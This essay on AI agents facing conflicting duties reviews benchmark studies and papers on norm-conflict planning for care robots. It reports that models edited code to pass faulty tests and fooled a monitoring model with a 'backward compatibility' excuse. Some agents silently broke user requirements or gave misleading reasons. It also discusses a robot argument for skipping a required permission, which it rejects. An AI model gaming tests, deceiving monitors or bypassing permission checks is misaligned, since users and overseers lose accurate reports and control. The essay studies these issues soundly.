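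GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions of short programming puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

These figures don't show how often the models reported the conflict. GPT-5 did not pass 46% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, but that could include runs where it explained the problem and runs where it tried to cheat and failed. This difference matters to a robot's designers because Ben would learn that he was about to miss his session only if the robot explained the problem.

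Two changes to the set-up reduced cheating sharply:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Conflicting puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Conflicting puzzles | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| A way to call for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to call for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

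The loosest instructions asked the model to satisfy the specification *and* pass all the tests, which gave it some excuse for breaking one requirement. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions didn't ask them to pass the tests.

In the second change, which is easy to copy, the researchers gave the models a fixed phrase to submit when they found an error in the task. Submitting it ended the run. Strict instructions already told the models to stop and explain, so having a specific action for this seems to have helped beyond the instruction alone. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell relatively little, so the models were not simply giving up on everything. The care robot's designers could likewise add an action called "report that I can't keep both promises" and count using it as a proper way to end a task.

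Zhong and colleagues also found that a model's excuses can fool a second model assigned to check it. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop some code from using outdated names for its settings. A test wrongly required the outdated name to take priority, and the model wrote code that obeyed the test, justifying this as "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would still work. Claude Opus 4, an earlier model that was monitoring for cheating, accepted the excuse. This is like giving Ben 10 minutes, recording a "short session", and offering a reason good enough to convince an inspector. Monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short puzzles, but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

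### Everyday requests that can't all be met

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 86 everyday tasks three times each. One language model played the user, and another labelled the tested models' behaviour, including how they responded when they couldn't satisfy all the user's requirements.

Suppose someone asks for a hotel that costs less than $100 and is within walking distance of the beach, but there isn't one. A helpful agent could explain this and suggest a cheap hotel on a bus route. Most GPT and Claude models generally did something like this, with exceptions among the smaller ones. The Qwen models, and especially Google's models, more often broke or changed a requirement without making that clear. A user might then book the hotel without realizing that it isn't within walking distance of the beach.

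Both kinds of agent in this example find the same compromise, but only the first tells the user about it. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent able to find a third option will also disclose it.

Song and colleagues found that instructions could change some of the models' habits easily and others hardly at all. The designers of a care robot should therefore check that an instruction to report conflicts works with the model they chose. The results for GPT and Claude models look better than those in *ImpossibleBench*, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. The programming agents in *ImpossibleBench* kept receiving reports of failed tests, which gave them a reason to cheat, whereas a user who wants a hotel by the beach puts less pressure on an agent to fake one.

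### Agents that represent different people

Disclosure becomes harder when the reason for a conflict is private. In *Trilemma* (2026), four AI agents divide a project on behalf of four employees. After past incidents with Bob, Alice and Carol have each privately told their agent that they refuse to work with him. Bob's role ties him to one task, and either Alice or Carol has to work on it with him, so the agents can't satisfy both women and staff the whole project.

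Agents frequently tried to keep their employee away from Bob without revealing her reason. Some gave the others a misleading reason, which added a breach of honesty to the conflict. Some held the same position but declined to explain it. Declining is clearly better because it protects the confidence without a lie, which is also why HAL should have told the astronauts that part of the mission was secret.

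Neither response gets the project staffed, though. To do that, Alice's agent could ask her whether she would accept working with Bob only in writing, or whether it may tell the manager about the incident. The agent shouldn't make either decision for her. The manager might also be able to change Bob's role, which none of the four agents can do by bargaining.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

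Developers have written rules for some of these situations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October 2025, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Every instruction has one of five levels of authority. From highest to lowest, they are:

1. Root: fixed rules from OpenAI that nobody can override, mostly prohibitions.
2. System: rules from OpenAI that can vary between products or groups of users.
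3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that the context can override, such as a rule against swearing when the user wants a pirate's voice.

If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, or the later one if they have equal authority. If the model can't fulfil an instruction, it should say so and then try to follow the rest. This last rule covers the hotel by the beach quite well.

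The rule about later instructions works when one person changes her mind. It would work badly for Ana and Ben, since the robot shouldn't drop Ana's session just because Ben asked second. OpenAI wrote the rule for a conversation, where the messages at the user level normally come from one user, so a robot that serves several people needs a different rule.

When two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. This makes sense if every rule is a prohibition of the form G¬X (the agent never does X), because an agent that does nothing obeys them all. It doesn't work for duties to act. The care robot has promised to eventually do A and eventually do B (FA and FB), so doing nothing breaks both promises.

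*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) defends a similar default for a narrower case, in which two equally authoritative sources disagree about an irreversible action, such as deleting records. The agent should obey the source that forbids the action, because it can usually still act later but often can't undo the action. The paper also argues that an agent should reveal a contradiction it can't resolve, since users can't correct a decision they don't know about. That argument applies even when the agent has chosen well.

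OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for writing explicit rules rather than relying on a sufficiently capable model to work all this out from a short instruction to be helpful and safe. Intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make when people disagree about values. Written rules also let the public see what the company intends and object to it. This is close to Wright's demand that people settle conflicts between duties in public, except that a company makes the final decision instead of a court or legislature.

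OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the rules. In its tests, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover everything in the rules, including tone and personality, so a model could score well and still handle conflicts badly.

### Millière's objection

The philosopher Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that training leaves language models poor at reasoning about conflicts between norms. Developers try to make their models helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can pull apart. If someone asks how to make a dangerous chemical, a complete answer would be helpful but not harmless. The argument goes roughly as follows:

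1. Developers collect prompts that might tempt a model to violate a norm, and people compare the model's possible answers.
2. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.
3. This gives the model dispositions to respond well to certain prompts, but no general ability to work out which norm matters more in a new situation.
4. An attacker can therefore write an unusual prompt that sets one norm against another, so that the model violates the more important one.
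5. People generally resist such tricks better, because they can stop and think about which norm applies and how strong it is.

Millière calls the result "shallow alignment" and thinks that models trained to reason before answering still have the problem.

In *ImpossibleBench*, changing the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, although the conflict between the tests and the specification stayed the same. This partly fits the picture above, because an agent that understood why it shouldn't fake a result would presumably need less prompting. But sensitivity to instructions is only weak evidence of shallowness, since a new employee might also behave differently after her manager told her to stop and report bad tests.

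Some evidence counts against Millière's argument. OpenAI found that its models that reason before answering generally followed its rules more often than faster models released around the same time. In *AgentHabit*, many recent models explained conflicts that their users hadn't mentioned. Millière could reply that neither result involves an attacker, and that explaining a conflict may be a trained habit that fails on an unfamiliar case. OpenAI concedes a partly similar point, that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

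Millière's main concern is deliberate misuse, which is less of a problem for a robot serving two honest residents. But a visitor to the care home could tell the robot that Ben has agreed to give up his exercises, and a model trying to help Ana might accept this without asking Ben. The language model that suggests "get a release from Ben" therefore shouldn't also decide whether he has given one.

A designer could test for shallow reasoning by describing one conflict in many ways. In some versions, she would change only the wording, the order of the requests or how insistent Ana sounds. In others, she would change a fact that matters, such as whether the resident with the wheelchair needs the charger. A model that reasons about the conflict should give the same answer throughout the first group and change it in the second.

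## When to stop searching, and what to do if nothing is found

A language model can keep suggesting options for as long as the robot prompts it, but the plans the robot already has may become impossible while it searches. Ana's session takes 50 minutes of a 120-minute shift, so the robot has to start it by minute 70. If it is still looking for a charger after that, it can't give her a full session, and after minute 90 it can't give Ben one either.

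In the train example, the driver has roughly ten seconds before the junction, after which the switch is useless. Kasenberg and colleagues think an agent should usually keep exploring plans until it has just enough time left to carry out the least bad one it has found. They don't say how to calculate when to stop.

### A simple stopping rule

The rule below is only an illustration. The fallback is the action the agent will take if its search ends without an acceptable third option. Let p be the chance of finding a better option in the next moment, and G the harm that option would avoid compared with the fallback. Let q be the chance of losing the fallback in that moment, and H the extra harm if the agent loses it. The agent should keep searching while

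p × G > q × H

The driver's fallback is to switch tracks, which kills one person. A working brake would save that person, so G is one death. If she misses the junction, five people die instead of one, so H is four deaths. Suppose that each second she spends trying the controls has a 2% chance of finding a brake. She can't judge the distance to the junction exactly, so q rises as the train gets closer:

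| Estimated time left | q | q × H | p × G | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.02 | Keep looking |
| 4 seconds | 0.4% | 0.016 | 0.02 | Keep looking |
| 3 seconds | 2% | 0.08 | 0.02 | Switch |
| 2 seconds | 15% | 0.6 | 0.02 | Switch |

She should switch with three or four seconds left, even though there may be a brake she hasn't found. If she knew exactly when the switch would stop working, q would be 0 until then, and she could set a deadline that left her time to throw it.

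The hardest number to estimate is p. Kasenberg and colleagues connect this difficulty with the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how a machine can tell which of many facts matter to what it is doing. They conclude that designers shouldn't expect an agent to solve every solvable case in time, only to try as well as current methods allow. A robot could base its estimate of p on earlier searches, and should lower it as it rules out the most likely places, since repeatedly checking the same map will rarely help.

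The rule can also stop a search too early, because it is based only on the next moment. Suppose the cab has a card that explains the controls, and the driver needs three seconds to read it. She has no chance of finding the brake in the first two seconds, so under the rule she would stop searching if there were any risk. She should treat the three seconds as one step, and compare the chance that the card helps with the chance that she misses the junction while reading it.

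### When looking can do harm

Reading a card costs only time, but pulling an unknown lever might make things worse. Let r be the chance that it does, and D the harm that would follow. The agent should then try the lever only if

p × G > q × H + r × D

Suppose the lever has a 2% chance of being the brake and a 1% chance of disabling the switch, which would cause four more deaths. Then p × G is 0.02, which is less than r × D at 0.04, so the driver should leave the lever alone even if she has plenty of time.

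Physical exploration can also destroy a solution, as when a robot uses up the battery charge it needed to reach a charger. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that when exploring is risky, the agent may do best to treat the situation as an ordinary dilemma and choose between the duties. They also think some physical exploration may be obligatory when it is very unlikely to hurt anyone.

If the care robot plans to serve Ana, its 10 spare minutes of battery are too few for a useful session with Ben. It can use them to look for a charger with little harm to either person. The 10 minutes must include the return journey, so if the robot drives directly away from Ana's room, it must turn back after 5 minutes.

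### Ranking the duties

If the search ends without finding a plan that satisfies both duties, the robot needs a way to choose among plans that each violate at least one. Grandi and colleagues describe a blood-delivery robot whose designers sort its values into ranked levels. Its planner compares two plans from the top level down. At the first level where they satisfy different values, it prefers a plan that satisfies all the values the other does and at least one more. In another version, the planner counts the values each plan satisfies.

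The designers also choose where to rank the robot's own goals. For the blood robot, avoiding danger always comes first, and arriving without delay ranks above avoiding annoyance only when a delivery is urgent. Grandi and colleagues would rule out putting delivery first, because the robot could then endanger people to save time.

A ranking makes it easy to explain why one plan beat another, because a single value or set of values decided it. But people have to agree on the order, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to doubt that a general order exists. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but the harm can be mild and the promise very important. Both duties can also come from the same rule, and it makes no sense to rank a rule above itself. The duties to Ana and Ben both come from "Keep your promises", so the ranking leaves their sessions tied.

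Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less able to express values that an agent can satisfy to varying degrees. If the robot's norm is that Ana gets 50 minutes, 49 minutes violates it as much as none would.

### The least costly violation

Weights allow finer comparisons. Kasenberg and Scheutz developed their method for an agent that can't be sure what its actions will lead to. An ordinary planner of this kind looks for the behaviour most likely to obey all the norms. In a conflict, that probability is zero whatever the agent does, so the planner can't tell a small violation from a terrible one. They solved this by letting the agent suspend a norm at a price:

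1. The designers write each norm in linear temporal logic and give it a weight. Keeping the rooms clean has a weight of 1, not talking to people while they speak 5, avoiding damage to the robot 200, and preventing injury to humans 40,000.
2. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which lists the probability of each possible result of each action.
3. A program converts each norm into an automaton, a simple mechanism that changes state as events happen and so tracks whether the agent is obeying the norm.
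4. At every time step, the agent chooses a physical action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends one, that norm's automaton skips the step and the agent pays the norm's weight.
5. The planner adds up these costs over time, counting later ones slightly less.
6. It then finds the behaviour with the lowest expected cost. This covers every state the agent might end up in, so the agent still has instructions after an unlucky result.

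If c(t) is the total weight of the norms suspended at step t, the cost is

c(0) + γc(1) + γ²c(2) + …

where γ (gamma) was 0.99 in their tests. While it acts, the agent also reviews its history and works out afresh which norms it is cheapest to count as suspended at each earlier step.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on their simulated vacuum cleaner, which shared two rooms with a simulated human:

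| Situation | Cost of the main options | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| The human keeps making messes | Not given | Vacuumed for as long as it could, then recharged |
| A puddle would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | Wait: 2.97; vacuum: 200 | Waited, cleaning the other room if necessary |
| There is broken glass, and the robot can't warn the human | Ignore: at least 5,001; vacuum: 200 | Vacuumed the glass and damaged itself |
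| There is broken glass, and the robot can warn the human, who is on the phone | Warn and leave the glass: 103.96; vacuum: 200 | Interrupted the call and left the glass |

The human has a 12.5% chance of changing rooms at each step, so ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of 1 for the mess plus 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,000 for the risk of injury. In the phone case, the robot takes one step to reach the human, who has an 80% chance of still being on the phone, so the penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass there forever adds a penalty of 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

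These choices are sensible, but the last one depends heavily on γ. If γ were 0.995, leaving the glass forever would carry a penalty of 200 and the interruption 3.98. Their total would exceed the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot would damage itself instead, even though the importance of each norm was unchanged. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

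Weights can also imply trade-offs that the designers may not have intended. Since 200 is 1/200 of 40,000, this robot would accept up to a 0.5% risk of injuring someone to avoid damaging itself. Few people would agree to that if asked directly.

The tests show that the method works in a small world where the robot knows all the probabilities and its designers have chosen all the weights. It would be hard to scale up, because the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. At each step the robot can keep or suspend each norm, so four norms give 16 combinations and 20 give more than a million.

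### What later work adds

Kasenberg and Scheutz's agent suspends a norm only for as long as it has to. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) starts with agents that must drop a conflicting norm permanently, then considers agents that can ignore one temporarily. The care robot should suspend norms temporarily, because breaking today's promise to Ben shouldn't free it from the rule about keeping promises.

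People also change norms while an agent is working. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, give the example of Karli, who tells an agent that it must share her health conditions with her children. Their method resolves conflicts among the norms and uses them to constrain the agent's plans. A care robot would similarly have to check that its weights still reflect what Ana and Ben want.

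An agent with false beliefs may also misjudge which violation is smallest. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) distinguishes the best decision given the agent's beliefs from the best decision given the facts. If the robot wrongly believes that nobody needs the wheelchair charger, using it is no violation by the first standard but a serious one by the second. The paper identifies conditions under which the two standards agree. Under these conditions, a program can quickly translate the choice into a standard problem called weighted partial MaxSAT, in which some statements must be true and each of the others carries a penalty if it is false. Designers can then use existing solvers, although solving the problem can still take a long time.

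Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, compared pricing violations with forbidding them. A simulated robot arm pushed a cube across a 3 × 3 grid whose centre was normally off-limits. One agent ignored the law. Another added a penalty to its plans for each violation it predicted, and a third discarded any action that it predicted would be a violation. Each made 400 runs:

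| Agent | Reached the goal | Kept the whole cube out of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the law | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Priced violations | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Forbade violations | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The penalty was low, equal to half a cell's width of progress, so the arm often incurred it to make more progress. A weight like the vacuum cleaner's 40,000 would work much more like a ban. The comparison also exaggerates the drawback of obedience, because an earlier violation could make the law freeze the third agent and keep it from reaching the goal.

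That agent still broke the rule in about a third of its runs, mostly because it misjudged where the cube was or would end up. With exact positions from the simulator, the same planner obeyed the rule 93% of the time. The researchers also treated the cube as slightly larger than it was, which raised compliance by up to 24 percentage points.

Designers can combine bans with weights. The care robot could discard any plan that leaves Ana on the floor after a fall, then use weights to compare plans that only shorten sessions. If every plan violated a ban, the robot would have to weigh those violations too.

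### Chance, refusal and handing over

When two plans rank equally, the robot can choose between them at random. Many philosophers who deny that genuine dilemmas exist say that the duty in such cases is to do one thing *or* the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can save either of two drowning people but not both. Few would say that she does wrong by saving one and not the other.

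A random choice is fair only if the claims really are equal. The promises to Ana and Ben might have equal weights only because the designers gave every promise the same number. The robot should draw lots once and keep to the result, or it may reach neither person, like Winfield's indecisive robot.

Refusing to act is safe only when doing nothing breaks no duty, so it would not have helped Sophie and doesn't help the care robot. An agent that does refuse should say so immediately, while somebody else still has time to help.

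The robot could hand the decision to a person, but asking takes time and puts pressure on people, and sometimes nobody answers. In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle imagine a care robot, Rob, whose patient wakes up in excruciating pain and asks for medication. Rob knows the drug would be harmless in this case, but it must get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any, and the wireless connection is down.

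They suggest that Rob could resolve the conflict by appealing to the principle that "ought" implies "can". It would reason that it can't get permission, so it has no duty to get it and may give the drug. This argument seems to overlook Rob's duty not to give drugs *without* permission, which it can easily obey by giving nothing. If Rob's argument worked, a robot could escape any safeguard of this kind by losing its connection. It would be better for the supervisor to decide in advance what Rob may do when the connection is down, such as giving one standard dose of a named painkiller.

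Scheutz and Malle also describe a first version of software for such cases. Before each action, the robot checks a list of impermissible ones. If the action is on the list, the robot does the following:

1. It looks for a permissible alternative, which may be a whole new plan.
2. If it finds none, it consults a moral reasoning component, if it has one, about whether not acting would be worse.
3. If not acting would be worse, it performs the action but leaves it on the list.
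4. Otherwise, it stops.

The robot rightly looks for a third option before it considers breaking a rule. Leaving the action on the list also keeps one exception from becoming a general permission.

### When every plan is forbidden

Under the fatalistic response in Lindner and colleagues' procedure, any plan will do because all are forbidden, so there is no need for a ranking, weights or a coin toss. The idea came partly from the group's earlier studies, in which some participants argued that neither option in a dilemma was morally better, so it didn't matter what the protagonist did.

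One forbidden plan can be much worse than another. In the Coal Dilemma, where the Asimovian principle forbids both options, a fatalistic robot may let four miners die instead of one. Because every plan breaks at least one of its promises to Ana and Ben, it could also break both. When an agent can't obey all its norms, Kasenberg and Scheutz's method compares how badly each plan breaks them.

"Any of them will do" is correct when the best plans are exactly tied, but only of those plans. Few people in Lindner and colleagues' study preferred the fatalistic answer, and a robot that gave it would have a poor explanation for the person it let down.

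### What the agent still owes

Even the best fallback breaks a duty. Moral residue is what the agent still owes afterwards, such as an explanation, an apology or a repair. Philosophers have mostly discussed it through feelings, and Bernard Williams, like Marcus, used those feelings as evidence for genuine dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France, who must either join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, who depends on him:

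1. Whichever he chooses, he will feel remorse or guilt about the other.
2. That feeling will be appropriate.
3. Remorse and guilt are appropriate only if he has done something wrong.
4. So he will do wrong whichever he chooses.

Critics reply that the appropriate feeling may be regret rather than remorse. Remorse includes the belief that one has done wrong, but regret doesn't. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain, although she has done nothing wrong. If the student should feel only regret, the argument doesn't show that he does wrong.

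Other critics doubt the third step, because people often owe something after acting rightly. For example, a coach who correctly picks Agnes for a team instead of Belinda should probably still encourage Belinda and help her improve. A robot's designers therefore don't have to settle whether genuine dilemmas exist, because the robot owes Ben something for his missed session even if serving Ana was the right choice.

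Hicks thinks regret is a problem for robots in particular. Someone who had to make a decision that killed children and felt nothing about it would be callous, even if every alternative was just as bad. People imagine robots as cold and calculating in this way. Hicks would like designers to build agents with "responsive capacities" that include regret, and admits that they might have to radically change how they design systems.

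Even before that change is made, the robot can tell Ben which plans it considered, why each one failed, and how it chose. A ranking makes this easy because the robot can name the deciding value. A robot that uses weights also has to explain what they stand for, since "Your session had a penalty of 30 and the other had a penalty of 50" would be accurate but not very helpful. The robot should also admit its mistake in promising 80 minutes of sessions on a 60-minute battery, rather than say only that it ran out of battery.

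The robot can also offer a repair, and its designers can write this into its norms in advance. Waldner and colleagues use a logic in which b₁ ⊗ b₂ means that the agent must do b₁ and, if it fails, must do b₂. The care robot's norm might be "give Ben his exercises today ⊗ give him the first session tomorrow". Even if the robot gives Ben that session, it has still broken today's promise, and he may prefer something else. The planner also shouldn't treat the repair as permission to skip the original duty. Otherwise, it could postpone Ben's exercises every day by offering him a session the next day.

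The robot should check that it actually broke the duty before repairing anything. In Waldner and colleagues' simulation, the law required an agent to move the cube out of the forbidden cell if it was there. For the agent that forbade violations, this repair duty applied 129 times, but in 68 of those cases (53%) the cube wasn't in the cell. A care robot that made similar errors might apologise to Ben for missing a session that he'd had.

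A record helps to catch such errors and prevent repeats. Waldner and colleagues logged each legal decision with the rule that applied, the facts the agent relied on and the verdict. They could then compare the log with what had happened to tell whether perception or reasoning had failed. Scheutz and Malle's software also stores when the robot looked for alternatives and when it proposed breaking a rule. The care robot's record would show that it made its second promise without checking its battery, a problem the manager can fix with a new rule.

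### Is a machine's apology empty?

An apology is harder for a machine than an explanation or a repair. Hicks doesn't discuss apologies, but the worry about regret leads to an objection. An apology normally expresses remorse, which involves feeling bad and believing that one has done wrong and is responsible for it. If a robot has neither the feeling nor the responsibility, its "sorry" is just a sound that people find soothing. It might even do harm if Ben accepts it and stops asking for his session.

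One reply is that an apology does more than express a feeling. It acknowledges that Ben was owed a session and didn't get it, through no fault of his own. It can also commit the robot to making up for the missed session. These parts are true or false whatever the robot feels, and Ben can check whether the robot comes tomorrow as promised. People accept something similar when an airline apologises for a cancelled flight, although an airline has no feelings.

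The reply doesn't justify everything a robot might say. A robot without feelings would be lying if it told Ben that it felt terrible. The robot also can't take over the responsibility of the people who set it up. If the care home knew that the battery was too small and let the robot make promises anyway, the manager should apologise too. The objection is strongest against a robot that apologises and changes nothing, but people would find that apology empty from a human as well.

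### The care robot with no way out

Suppose again that Ana needs at least 45 minutes and Ben at least 20, so no split of the battery can help both. The robot has no charger it can use during the shift. Ana and Ben have both said they can't wait until tomorrow, and all the staff are dealing with an emergency. By minute 10, the robot has checked the map, messaged the nurse and the manager, and tested every suggestion from its language model.

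The robot is unlikely to find anything new by standing still, and it can listen for a reply from the nurse while it works, so it stops searching and chooses. Doing nothing would break both promises. A ranking can't separate the promises, and weighting them by minutes would favour Ana only because her session is longer. The robot has no evidence that either person needs the exercise more, so it draws at random with equal chances, and Ana wins.

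Before it starts walking with Ana, the robot tells Ben that he will miss his session unless a nurse becomes free. It explains that it promised more than its battery could supply, and that it drew lots between him and another resident. It says it is sorry he is missing his exercises, without claiming to feel bad, and offers him the first session tomorrow. A nurse could start Ben's 30-minute session as late as minute 90, so the robot leaves its request for a nurse open while it walks with Ana for her full 50 minutes.

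If no nurse comes, the robot records Ben's missed session as a promise it broke and reports the cause to the manager. If Ben accepts the offer, tomorrow's plan has to begin with his exercises, and the robot shouldn't promise anyone else a session until it has checked that it will have enough battery left.
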